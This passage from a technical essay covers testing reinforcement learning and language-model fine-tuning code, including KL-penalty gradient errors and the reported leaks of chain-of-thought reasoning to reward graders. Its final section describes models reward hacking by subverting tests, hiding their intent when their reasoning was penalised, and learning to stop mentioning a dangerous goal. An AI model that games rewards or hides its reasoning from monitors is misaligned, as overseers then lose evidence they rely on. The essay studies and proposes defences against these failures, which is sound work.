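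High coverage is better than low coverage, since no test can catch an error in a line that never runs. Beyond ensuring that lines run, though, coverage is a weak guide to how well tests catch errors. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes assembled 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted the mutants each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more, largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was only low to moderate. Those programs were ordinary software, and coverage is probably a worse guide for learning code, which often lacks a test oracle.

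### Mutants in reinforcement learning code

Mutation testing measures which errors the tests detect, not which lines they run. Wang's table can serve as a small, unintended experiment of this kind if we treat −log(1 − D) as the correct program and log D as a mutant that differs in one line. Whether a benchmark detects the mutant depends on the environment. Both programs score 1.10 on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper the correct one scores 1.01 and the mutant scores 0.00. Fixed-length episodes, which make the benchmark fairer, would probably also hide this mutant.

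Because correct agents' scores vary too, the tester needs a rule for how large a difference counts as catching a mutant. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) compared several rules and found that the choice of rule can change whether a mutant counts as caught.

*muPRL* (2024) based its mutations on real faults that developers had reported in public code repositories. Its experiments showed that the mutants could be used to distinguish strong generators of test scenarios from weak ones. A scenario is a situation for testing a trained agent, such as a starting position. The mutants therefore measure how well a set of scenarios exposes a badly trained agent, not how well a library's unit tests expose a faulty line of code. A test suite with 98% coverage could be good or bad at exposing faulty lines.

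### Checking the reward as well as the policy

These tests all evaluate the policy, which isn't enough for a reward learning program because a good policy can come from a wrong reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many rewards fit the same expert behaviour. Some differ only in ways that never affect the best policy, such as a positive scale factor. Others lead to different behaviour, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

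One of Freire and colleagues' tasks makes this concrete. The agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the pair determines the reward.

| Choices | True reward | Learned reward, if each 1 earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The expert always chooses 1 twice. A program given only these demonstrations may learn that choosing 1 is good in itself. A policy trained on that reward copies the expert and gets a perfect score. But if the agent starts after a first choice of 0, the learned reward leads it to −1 instead of 1. In the experiment, when agents began from this new start, algorithms that learned rewards for actions from demonstrations did worse than random actions. The only successful algorithm learned from comparisons, since it could compare the outcomes the agent would encounter.

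An agent can perform well even when its reward network has learned nothing. In the two tasks with rewards of +1 and −1, Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns from comparisons between clips of equal length. In each task, all clips of the same length have the same total reward, so the comparisons contain no information and the reward network keeps its random initial values. In some runs those values happened to favour the right choice, and the agent performed as well as the expert.

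Comparing the learned reward with the true one directly would expose both failures. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because equivalent rewards can have very different values. They can differ by rescaling or by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step and never changes the best policy. Here Φ is any function of the state, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount. AIRL is designed to learn a shaped reward, and the imitation library removes the shaping before using the reward in a new test.

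*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), offers a general method that converts both rewards to a standard form in which the shaping cancels, then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the task with two choices, correlating the totals in the table is enough. The result is 0.27, although the policy's score was perfect.

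The method needs a true reward to compare with, so it suits programmer-designed test tasks rather than rewards learned from real people. The result also depends on which steps the tester includes. If they all come from the demonstrations, the comparison misses the same states that the learning program never saw. A large distance doesn't necessarily indicate a coding error, either. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2024) found that a different reinforcement learning algorithm made AIRL much better at imitating the expert, but AIRL's ability to recover a reward that works in new settings remained limited.

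## Sign and gradient errors in language model fine-tuning

Reward learning is also a standard way to fine-tune language models. Developers collect people's comparisons of sample texts, train a reward model on them, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write texts that score well. For tasks such as mathematics, a program that checks the final answer can supply the reward instead. In both cases, training usually aims to maximise

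J = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a text that the policy π writes, r(y) is its reward, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this training. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where both averages are over texts from π. It is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to earn a high reward.

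### Two flipped signs

OpenAI fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human preferences. One task was to continue a passage with positive sentiment. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes how a refactor, a rewrite that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the refactor also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

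This account is puzzling at first, because a KL penalty with the wrong sign rewards the model for moving away from the reference, which should make its text less natural. OpenAI doesn't show the code, so what follows is a reconstruction. Suppose the program combined both terms into a single reward, R = r − βk, where k = log(π/π_ref). If the refactor flipped the sign in front of β and also the sign of the total, the program would maximise

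−(r + βk) = −r − βk

The KL term has changed sign twice, so it works as intended, while the reward has changed sign once. Flipping only the total would give −r + βk, which rewards the model for diverging from the reference model. That fits OpenAI's remark that a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text.

The formula for the best policy shows why the output was fluent. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the policy that maximises J as

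π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose β is 0.5 and two texts are equally likely under the reference model, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1. Under the best policy, the first text is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second. Flipping the sign of the reward reverses these odds. With either sign, gibberish that is very unlikely under the reference model usually remains very unlikely.

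A toy test would have caught the error. It replaces the language model with a policy that chooses between two words and starts out identical to the reference. The reward is 1 for the first word and 0 for the second, and the test passes if one update makes the first word more likely. The KL penalty has zero gradient at this starting point, so the test fails if the reward's sign is flipped. A second test sets both rewards to zero, starts the policy away from the reference and passes if the update brings it closer. This test detects a flipped penalty, but the reconstructed program would pass it. Both tests should run the complete update code, because a test of the reward function alone would miss a sign change later in the update.

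OpenAI suggests a different safeguard, modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, that would let any labeller halt a run. One sample would have been enough for a reader to see that something was wrong. But a labeller can intervene only after training has begun to go wrong, whereas the toy test runs before training and takes under a second. Such tests also suit systems like OpenAI's, which combined data collection, reward model training and fine-tuning, because the team found it awkward to debug one component in isolation.

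### Estimating the divergence from samples

A wrong gradient is harder to notice than a wrong sign. Nobody can compute the KL divergence of a language model exactly, because it involves every possible text, so programs estimate it from the texts that the policy writes. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analyse two common estimators. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

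K1 = −log w

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the quantity inside the definition of the divergence, so its average is correct. K3 adds w − 1, which averages zero because

Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 = Σ π_ref(y) − 1 = 0

Both are therefore unbiased estimators of the divergence. K3 has the advantage of never being negative, and it usually varies less from text to text. John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described it in a blog post. In 2024, DeepSeek researchers adopted it in GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and rates each one relative to the others.

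A program can use an estimator in the reward or in the loss. For the reward, the program computes K for each text, treats it as a fixed number and subtracts β times K from the text's reward. For the loss, the program adds β times the estimator's formula to the loss and differentiates it automatically.

### The two parts of the gradient

The parameters affect the average of K in two ways. They change the value of K for a given text, and they change how often the policy writes that text. The product rule separates the two effects:

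∇ Σ π(y)K(y) = Σ π(y)∇K(y) + Σ K(y)∇π(y)

= E[∇K] + E[K · ∇log π]

The second line uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π. Putting K in the loss gives only E[∇K], because automatic differentiation treats the sampled texts as fixed and leaves out how their probabilities change with the policy. Putting K in the reward gives only E[K · ∇log π]. Either choice is correct only if the term it omits averages to zero.

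For K1, E[∇K] is the average of ∇log π, which equals Σ ∇π(y). This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. K1 therefore gives the right gradient when it is in the reward, but adds noise and no penalty when it is in the loss.

For K3, neither part is zero in general. Its derivative is (1 − w) · ∇log π, which has the average

E[∇K3] = −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y)

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped. Most researchers call this divergence the forward KL and the one in J the reverse KL, although Tang and Munos swap the names. Both are zero when the models match, but they penalise mismatches differently.

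### A policy with two words

A small example makes the differences concrete. A policy chooses word A with probability p = 0.8 and word B with probability 0.2, while the reference gives each word 0.5. The only parameter is the log-odds, θ = log(p/(1 − p)), so ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.2 for A and −p = −0.8 for B. The divergence is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

and its slope is p(1 − p)θ = 0.16 × 1.386 = 0.222. The slope is positive, so a correct penalty lowers θ and moves p back toward 0.5.

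The table includes one more estimator from Schulman's post, K2 = ½(log w)².

| Estimator and place | Average estimate of the KL | Gradient if the draw is A | Gradient if the draw is B | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.193 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.193 | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.193 | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |
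| K2 in the loss | 0.172 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |

Putting K3 in the loss pulls the policy back toward the reference 35% too strongly. Putting it in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference, and when the reference is 0.5, this happens for every p except 0.5. The two K3 gradients sum to 0.222, as the product rule requires.

K2 has the wrong average value but the right gradient when it is used in the loss, as Tang and Munos point out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that K2 in the loss has the same average gradient as K1 in the reward whenever the texts come from the current policy. A unit test that compared each estimate with the exact divergence would reject K2, and would accept K1 and K3 even where their gradients are wrong.

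### Testing the average gradient

A better test compares the program's average gradient with the exact slope, 0.222. With K1 in the loss, the gradient has a standard deviation of 0.4, so after about 80 draws its average is typically five standard errors from the exact slope. With K3 in the loss, the average gradient is closer to the exact slope, so detecting the error at the same level takes about 830 draws, which still takes only a moment with two words.

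The tester can also avoid sampling by running the code once on each word and weighting the resulting gradients by the words' probabilities. If the code is correct, the sum equals the exact slope apart from rounding, so the test has practically no false alarms. The tester can compute the slope from a finite difference of the exact divergence instead of deriving it by hand.

The test can't detect these errors when the policy equals the reference, because all five average gradients are then zero. Fine-tuning normally starts at this point, so a test run before the first update would miss all the errors. A policy close to the reference isn't much better. At p = 0.55, the correct slope is 0.0497 and K3 in the loss gives 0.0500, so a sampling test would need about 23,000 draws to distinguish them.

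An incorrect gradient can also pass a test on a single policy by coincidence. Tang and Munos consider a family of estimators, −log w + λ(w − 1), which includes K1 (λ = 0) and K3 (λ = 1). Every member has the right average value, because w − 1 averages zero. When the estimator is used in the loss, however, its average gradient is λ times that of the forward KL, so λ determines the strength of the penalty when it should affect only the noise. With λ = 0.74, the two-word test would pass at p = 0.8 but fail at p = 0.9. Testing several policies makes such a coincidence unlikely, but only a proof can cover every policy.

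#### Texts of more than one word

Testing a single word choice can't reveal every error, because in a longer text each word affects what comes later. Suppose a second word follows. After A, the policy again has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 against a reference of 0.5 each, and after B it matches the reference. Choosing A therefore adds a divergence of 0.193 at the second word, and the slope of the total divergence with respect to θ becomes 0.222 + 0.16 × 0.193 = 0.253.

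Many programs treat each word's penalty separately and would still compute 0.222, even with a correct gradient for each word. To include the later effects, the program has to weight the gradient for each word by the sum of the log-ratios from that word to the end of the text:

Σₜ (Σ_{s≥t} log(π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s))) · ∇log π(yₜ)

In a language model, each word's probability depends on the words before it. The sum for a word can omit earlier log-ratios because the word can't affect what came before it.

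Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind on sequences of zeros and ones. The probability that the next digit is 1 depends on how many ones have already appeared:

p = σ(a + b · number of ones so far)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The reference has the same form with different values of a and b. This model is small enough to calculate the exact divergence and its slopes, yet early digits still affect later ones. In each of 200 trials, the researchers drew 1,000 sequences and estimated the slopes with respect to a and b. Only K1 in the reward had a consistently low bias. K3 in the reward had the largest bias, while K1 in the loss had a fairly low variance but a high bias.

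### Training with the wrong gradient

Shah and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. The results matched the analysis, except that putting K3 in the loss worked better than one might expect.

| Estimator and place | Gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
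| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the stable Qwen runs did about as well as runs without any penalty, which is expected if the penalty's gradient averages zero. Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β. The researchers suggest that noise caused the instability, since the penalty's gradient adds variance even though it averages zero.

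Training with K3 in the loss was stable, probably because the forward KL also pulls the policy toward the reference. A test that checked only for stable training and a rising score would pass it. But the resulting models were weaker than those trained with K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher.

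The bias may explain only part of these gaps. The same β pulls the model toward the reference by different amounts under different gradients, and lower values of β generally gave better scores. On a separate task, predicting what code does, training with no penalty worked best, so an error that weakened the penalty could have improved the score. A comparison within one estimator is more informative. When Shah and colleagues put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the average gradient correct, Qwen did better than with K3 in the loss alone. They also measured how far the models had moved from the reference and how varied their output was, but concede that neither explains the difference in performance.

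The size of the error depends on how far the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found that K3 in the loss gave much the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient. The policy had stayed close to the reference, where the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, using only the divergence as the loss. These models started far apart, and the correct gradient for each word steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress. Including the effect on later words helped further.

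Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the factors that multiply ∇log π. The correct factor is −log w, while K3 in the loss gives 1 − w. These are nearly equal when w is close to 1. If the policy makes a text 100 times as likely as the reference does, the correct factor is 4.6 and K3's is 0.99, so the penalty is too weak to bring the policy back. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99. The policy seldom writes such texts, but one of them can cause a huge update.

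### An error or a design choice

Tang and Munos call differentiating these estimates "a bug rather than a design". Using K3 in the loss is an implementation error if the specification is J. But GRPO's published objective contains K3 itself, averaged over texts from an earlier copy of the policy. That copy stays fixed during the update, so the exact gradient of the published formula is the average of ∇K3, and a program that computes it follows the paper. As with GAIL's reward formula, comparing the code with the paper line by line would reveal no error.

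The reason for choosing K3 supports the first reading. According to Liu and colleagues, the GRPO paper justified K3 as an unbiased estimator of the divergence, which suggests its authors wanted the penalty in J and assumed a good estimate would have a good gradient. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives the same justification, and recommends K3 because it has lower variance and is never negative.

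*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the direction of the divergence as one of several design choices. It shows that the average of K3 equals a generalised divergence for distributions that need not add up to 1. A language model's probabilities add up to 1, so the generalised divergence equals the ordinary one and has the same gradient. The result therefore doesn't justify differentiating K3 alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRPO's penalty lacks a necessary weight, because the texts come from an older policy than the one in training.

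#### Two different optimal policies

The choice of divergence affects what the model learns. Suppose word A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, with a reference of 0.5 and β = 0.1. J is highest at θ = 10, where the policy picks B about once in 22,000 draws. With K3 in the loss, training instead settles where the pull of the reward equals that of the forward KL:

p(1 − p) = 0.1 · (p − 0.5)

The solution is p = 0.952, so the policy still picks B about once in 21 draws. Someone who chose β = 0.1 based on J has trained a very different model from the one they specified, though people who want varied output may prefer this policy.

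Evidence supports deliberately using the forward KL in some settings. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They computed the divergence exactly for the most likely words and estimated the rest, so the gradient was correct for either direction. The model averaged 42.3% with the forward KL and 36.4% with the reverse KL. Adding a term that encouraged variety raised the reverse-KL score to 42.5% and made little difference to the forward-KL score, which suggests that the advantage came from keeping the output varied. These results suggest that the accidental target of K3 in the loss can be useful, although K3 in the loss still doesn't give a correct gradient for J.

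#### Whether to count later words

Zhang and Ba also argue against the correction for later words because, in long chains of reasoning, it penalises each word for all the divergence that follows. They recommend penalising each word separately, even though the full version "may seem more 'correct'" for J. As evidence, they compare their program with WARP, an earlier method whose penalty covers the whole text. Both used a slowly updated copy of the policy as the reference. WARP averaged 10.6% on the search task, and their per-word version averaged 34.8%. Other differences between the methods may account for some of this gap.

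Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They consider the effect on later words essential and add it as a separate correction. On their largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, the chance of solving a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition in 16 attempts was 64% with this correction and 51% with the usual penalty in the loss. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better, at 47% against 41%. They also found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, at least on their smallest model.

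Yao and colleagues report another result that seems to contradict Shah and colleagues. Putting the KL penalty in the reward made training collapse on all three of their models, even though this placement gave the correct gradient and the best scores in the earlier study. The likely reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, whereas the method in Shah and colleagues' main experiments only subtracts an average.

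Suppose that every answer in a group is correct and earns a reward of 1. With the penalty in the reward, answer i has 1 − βKᵢ, and after GRPO's normalisation it has

−(Kᵢ − K̄)/s_K

where K̄ and s_K are the average and standard deviation of K in the group. β has cancelled out, so a penalty that should be negligible acts at full strength. A gradient test of the penalty by itself would pass, because the error arises only when the program combines it with the reward and normalises the result. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising the original rewards first and adding the penalty afterwards.

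### Corrections in current software

One way to correct K3 is to multiply it by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that wrote the texts, and to differentiate the product. If the two policies are the same, this ratio equals 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. But its gradient is ∇log π, so the product has the gradient

∇K3 + K3 · ∇log π

which contains both parts. In the two-word example, this gives 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. If π_old is an earlier policy, the ratio also corrects for the difference between the two, at least for each word separately. DeepSeek adopted this correction for its own model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which reports that it removes systematic errors and helps training converge. The organisation that popularised K3 in the loss thus treats the old gradient as something to fix. The corrected version still leaves out the effect on later words.

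Using K2 in the loss is simpler. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine many words at once. For these models, K3 would contain the exponential of a difference computed over the whole text, and that exponential can become enormous. In a comparison on Sudoku puzzles, learning was stable with K2 but not with K1 or K3.

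Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in the verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL libraries. Another library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL term from the loss. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice is to use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for training reasoning, no KL penalty.

Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, *GRPO Trainer*, still gives K3 in the loss as the formula for the KL penalty. The option `use_bias_correction_kl` applies DeepSeek's correction, but it is off by default. The default β is 0 because several studies found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO. Most users therefore never encounter the error, but anyone who sets β above 0 and changes nothing else gets the uncorrected gradient. At β = 0, TRL doesn't load the reference model, so a test that trains with the default settings can't detect any error in the penalty, including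 a flipped sign.

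## Hidden reasoning exposed to reward graders

A training program can have an error in a formula, as with the KL penalty, or it can apply the right formula to the wrong text. Recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep this text away from the code that computes rewards, but in 2026 both disclosed that some of their training had exposed it to that code.

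### Why laboratories leave reasoning ungraded

A person or another model can read a model's reasoning and look for plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this catches exploits such as subverting the tests in a coding task. When OpenAI penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. A model rewarded for its reasoning may therefore learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes monitoring less useful. Anthropic relies on such monitoring for its own staff's use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes one monitor that covers answers and reasoning for most internal users.

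During reinforcement learning, each episode produces a record of the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and its final answer. The environment's code selects which parts of the record to pass to the grader. The grader may be a short program that checks a number, or a language model that scores the work against written criteria. The training program then uses the score to make everything the model wrote, including the reasoning, more or less likely.

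Correct code therefore trains the reasoning too, but only through its results. Let x be the task, z the reasoning and y everything else the model wrote or did. The reward R must satisfy

R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y) for every z and z′

Even when the grader can't see the reasoning, reward and reasoning will be correlated, because good reasoning tends to produce good answers. A test that required reward and reasoning to be uncorrelated would therefore fail on correct code.

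One wrong line can expose the reasoning to the grader, for instance by passing it the whole record. In the blog post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, guesses at how this happened at Anthropic. Many teams may have written environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking that all of them left the reasoning out of the grader's input.

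### The incidents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) disclosed that reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The faulty environments involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are learned graders. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reader commenting on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* wrote that it also affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

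When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it reported a separate leak that, according to Redwood Research, affected less than 0.01% of training episodes, concentrated near the end of training. It had apparently not noticed the much larger leak in the same training. Claude Opus 4's training also exposed reasoning to graders, but Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Without a clear specification, it is hard to call that case an implementation error.

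In May 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that language model graders had been given the reasoning of several recent models during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found these cases by building a system to detect graded reasoning automatically and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI did not notice the error until after training.

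In May, Anthropic reported another case, in which technical errors had exposed the reasoning in roughly 0.1% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, gave the affected share only as "a small fraction of episodes". By August, Anthropic estimated the share at no less than 2.7%, according to a news summary on the investment platform Webull. New controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. The alignment risk update in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions no such error, though one may still have occurred.

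### Why performance tests stay silent

A grader that can read the reasoning still rewards correct answers, so the model keeps improving at its tasks. Suppose a model initially reasons candidly half the time and guardedly the other half, and solves a task equally well either way. The grader deducts 0.01 points for candid reasoning. If p is the probability of candid reasoning and θ is its log-odds, the average gradient with respect to θ is −0.01 × p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, p falls from 50% to 10% in about 1,330 updates. The success rate doesn't change, and the average reward rises by 0.004.

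With a grader penalty of 0.001, the same change takes ten times as many updates. A weak preference in the grader therefore delays the effect but doesn't prevent it, unless something else, such as a KL penalty, limits how far the model can move. With β = 0.05 and a grader penalty of 0.01, the best policy still reasons candidly 45% of the time, but many recipes omit the KL term.

Anthropic's checks on its training were aimed at other problems. Before training, it examined the environments for mismatches between task and reward and for reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. It found and fixed many faults this way. Anthropic also tested its monitoring of training episodes on known reward hacks, much as one tests a test suite with mutants, and about 90% of them showed up in the monitoring often enough to count as a severe issue. Neither check was designed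 to compare the grader's input with what the grader should have received.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research proposes testing the required property directly. The tester samples some episodes, changes only the reasoning in each record, and has the reward code score both versions. This is a metamorphic relation under which the score must stay the same. If the reward code is deterministic, any difference is a failure. If the grader is a language model, its scores vary between runs on identical input, so a difference counts as a failure only if it exceeds that variation.

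Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and repeated scores for the same record have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.41. The tester adds a sentence to the reasoning that admits an intention to cheat, and an exposed grader responds by lowering the score by 2 points on average. For a false alarm rate of 0.001 and a power of 0.9, the test needs

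n = ((3.09 + 1.28) × 1.41/2)² ≈ 10 episodes

If the sentence lowered the score by only 0.1 points, the test would need about 3,800.

These figures apply to a single faulty environment. If the tester pools all environments and only 8% of the episodes are exposed, the average drop shrinks from 2 points to 0.16, and the test needs about 1,500 episodes. Testing ten episodes from each environment is more informative because it also locates the fault. With 1,000 environments, the tester should expect about one false alarm and would have to repeat any test that failed.

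Swapping in reasoning from another episode may not change the score, even if the grader sees it, because both versions look acceptable. An admission of cheating is a better test because a grader that saw it would probably lower the score. If the specification penalizes long reasoning, the replacement must be the same length as the original, or correct code will fail.

#### Searching the grader's input

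A tester can avoid the noise in the score by instead putting a random string of characters in the reasoning and searching for it in the text that reaches the grader. One episode per environment is usually enough, and the string would almost never appear there by chance. Another commenter on the Redwood post argues that such checks are routine in software development. Integration tests, which check how the parts of a program work together, could confirm before each major run that no reasoning reaches a grader.

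The two methods detect slightly different things. Searching for the string finds exposed reasoning even if it doesn't affect the score, but misses reasoning that another program summarises before it reaches the grader, even though the summary could still change the score.

This difference is relevant to a disagreement in the same comments. One reader argued that Anthropic's error had no effect, because a grader for office or science tasks only needs to check whether the model completed the task. Someone replied that a learned grader would mark a model down for stating a plan to cheat, even if the grader's instructions concerned only the task. Rescoring affected episodes with altered reasoning would show who was right about each environment.

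### How many inputs an audit must inspect

The simplest safeguard is to read some of the grader's inputs. If a share s of episodes is exposed and an auditor reads n inputs chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one exposed input is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Redwood Research suggests that 100 inputs would probably have been enough to find the 8% error. The formula supports this, but the other incidents would have been harder to find.

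| Training run | Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% | at least 94% | at most 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier leak | below 0.01% | below 1% | at least 30,000 |

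An auditor who checks 100 inputs and finds no exposed reasoning can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share of inputs that expose it is below about 3%. To show that the share is below Anthropic's target of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 inputs with no exposures.

The table assumes that the auditor recognises every exposed input. Redwood Research states the same condition, since an auditor who doesn't know that the reasoning should be absent may see it without realising that it is an error. If auditors notice half of the exposed inputs, the chance of finding the 8% error in 100 inputs is still 98%. For the rarer errors, they would need to check twice as many inputs.

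Random sampling requires more inputs than necessary here because the fault is in an environment's code. If a faulty environment exposes the reasoning in every episode, checking one input from each environment will reveal the fault, however rarely training uses that environment. With 1,000 environments, the auditor needs 1,000 inputs instead of 30,000. This method can miss the fault if the code exposes reasoning only under certain conditions, such as after a time-out.

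Timing can also guide the sampling. The earlier Opus 4.6 leak was concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood Research thinks it could still have affected the model's behaviour. If all of the exposed 0.01% of episodes fell within the last 1% of training episodes, they would make up 1% of those late episodes, and sampling about 300 inputs from them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one exposed episode.

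A program can check every episode for passages that appear in both the reasoning and the grader's input, so nobody needs to read these inputs. Redwood Research estimates that noticing Anthropic's error should have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, but this is very little work compared with training a frontier model.

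### What OpenAI's evidence can rule out

OpenAI investigated whether its error had made its models' reasoning less informative, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different instructions. Redwood's test was similar, but it altered the reasoning instead of removing it.

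OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to someone monitoring its behaviour. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose, and the amounts of training it tried weren't enough to change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

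Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about deploying the models. A large effect on the grader would have shown up in the comparison, so the remaining doubt is about weak or rare effects.

If two graders with slightly different instructions disagree on 3% of episodes, as they might, the comparison can't rule out a further 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning. Scoring more episodes wouldn't fully solve this, because giving a grader the reasoning also changes its instructions, and either change could alter the score. In the example with candid and guarded reasoning, a 1% effect was enough to change the model's habits within 1,330 updates.

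A rare effect might not show up in any of the three kinds of evidence. In the review's example, the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model then learns to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score doesn't change. The reviewer estimates a probability of about 3% that training suppressed something of this kind. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The main loss would be the evidence that the model had such a goal.

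The review contains an arithmetic error that makes this scenario look stronger than it is. It multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 episodes in a million. The reviewer argues that the training may have been so large that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it exceeds the amount used in almost all research on how quickly graded reasoning degrades. The correct fraction is a tenth of that, or about 150 million tokens if the whole run had ten trillion, as the reviewer guesses.

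Finding no effect therefore only sets an upper limit on the effects that the study measured, and more noise makes that limit higher. The review suggests that dividing the average difference in reward with and without access to the reasoning by the standard deviation of the reward during training would be more useful than the rate of agreement. That ratio would indicate how much of the training signal came from the reasoning.

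Deliberately inserting the rare dangerous statement would help even more, because a random sample of 1,000 affected episodes has a 37% chance of not containing it. A tester can insert it into ten records and measure directly how the grader responds. If the score doesn't change, the imagined scenario becomes much less likely, although a grader may respond differently to an inserted sentence than to one the model wrote itself.

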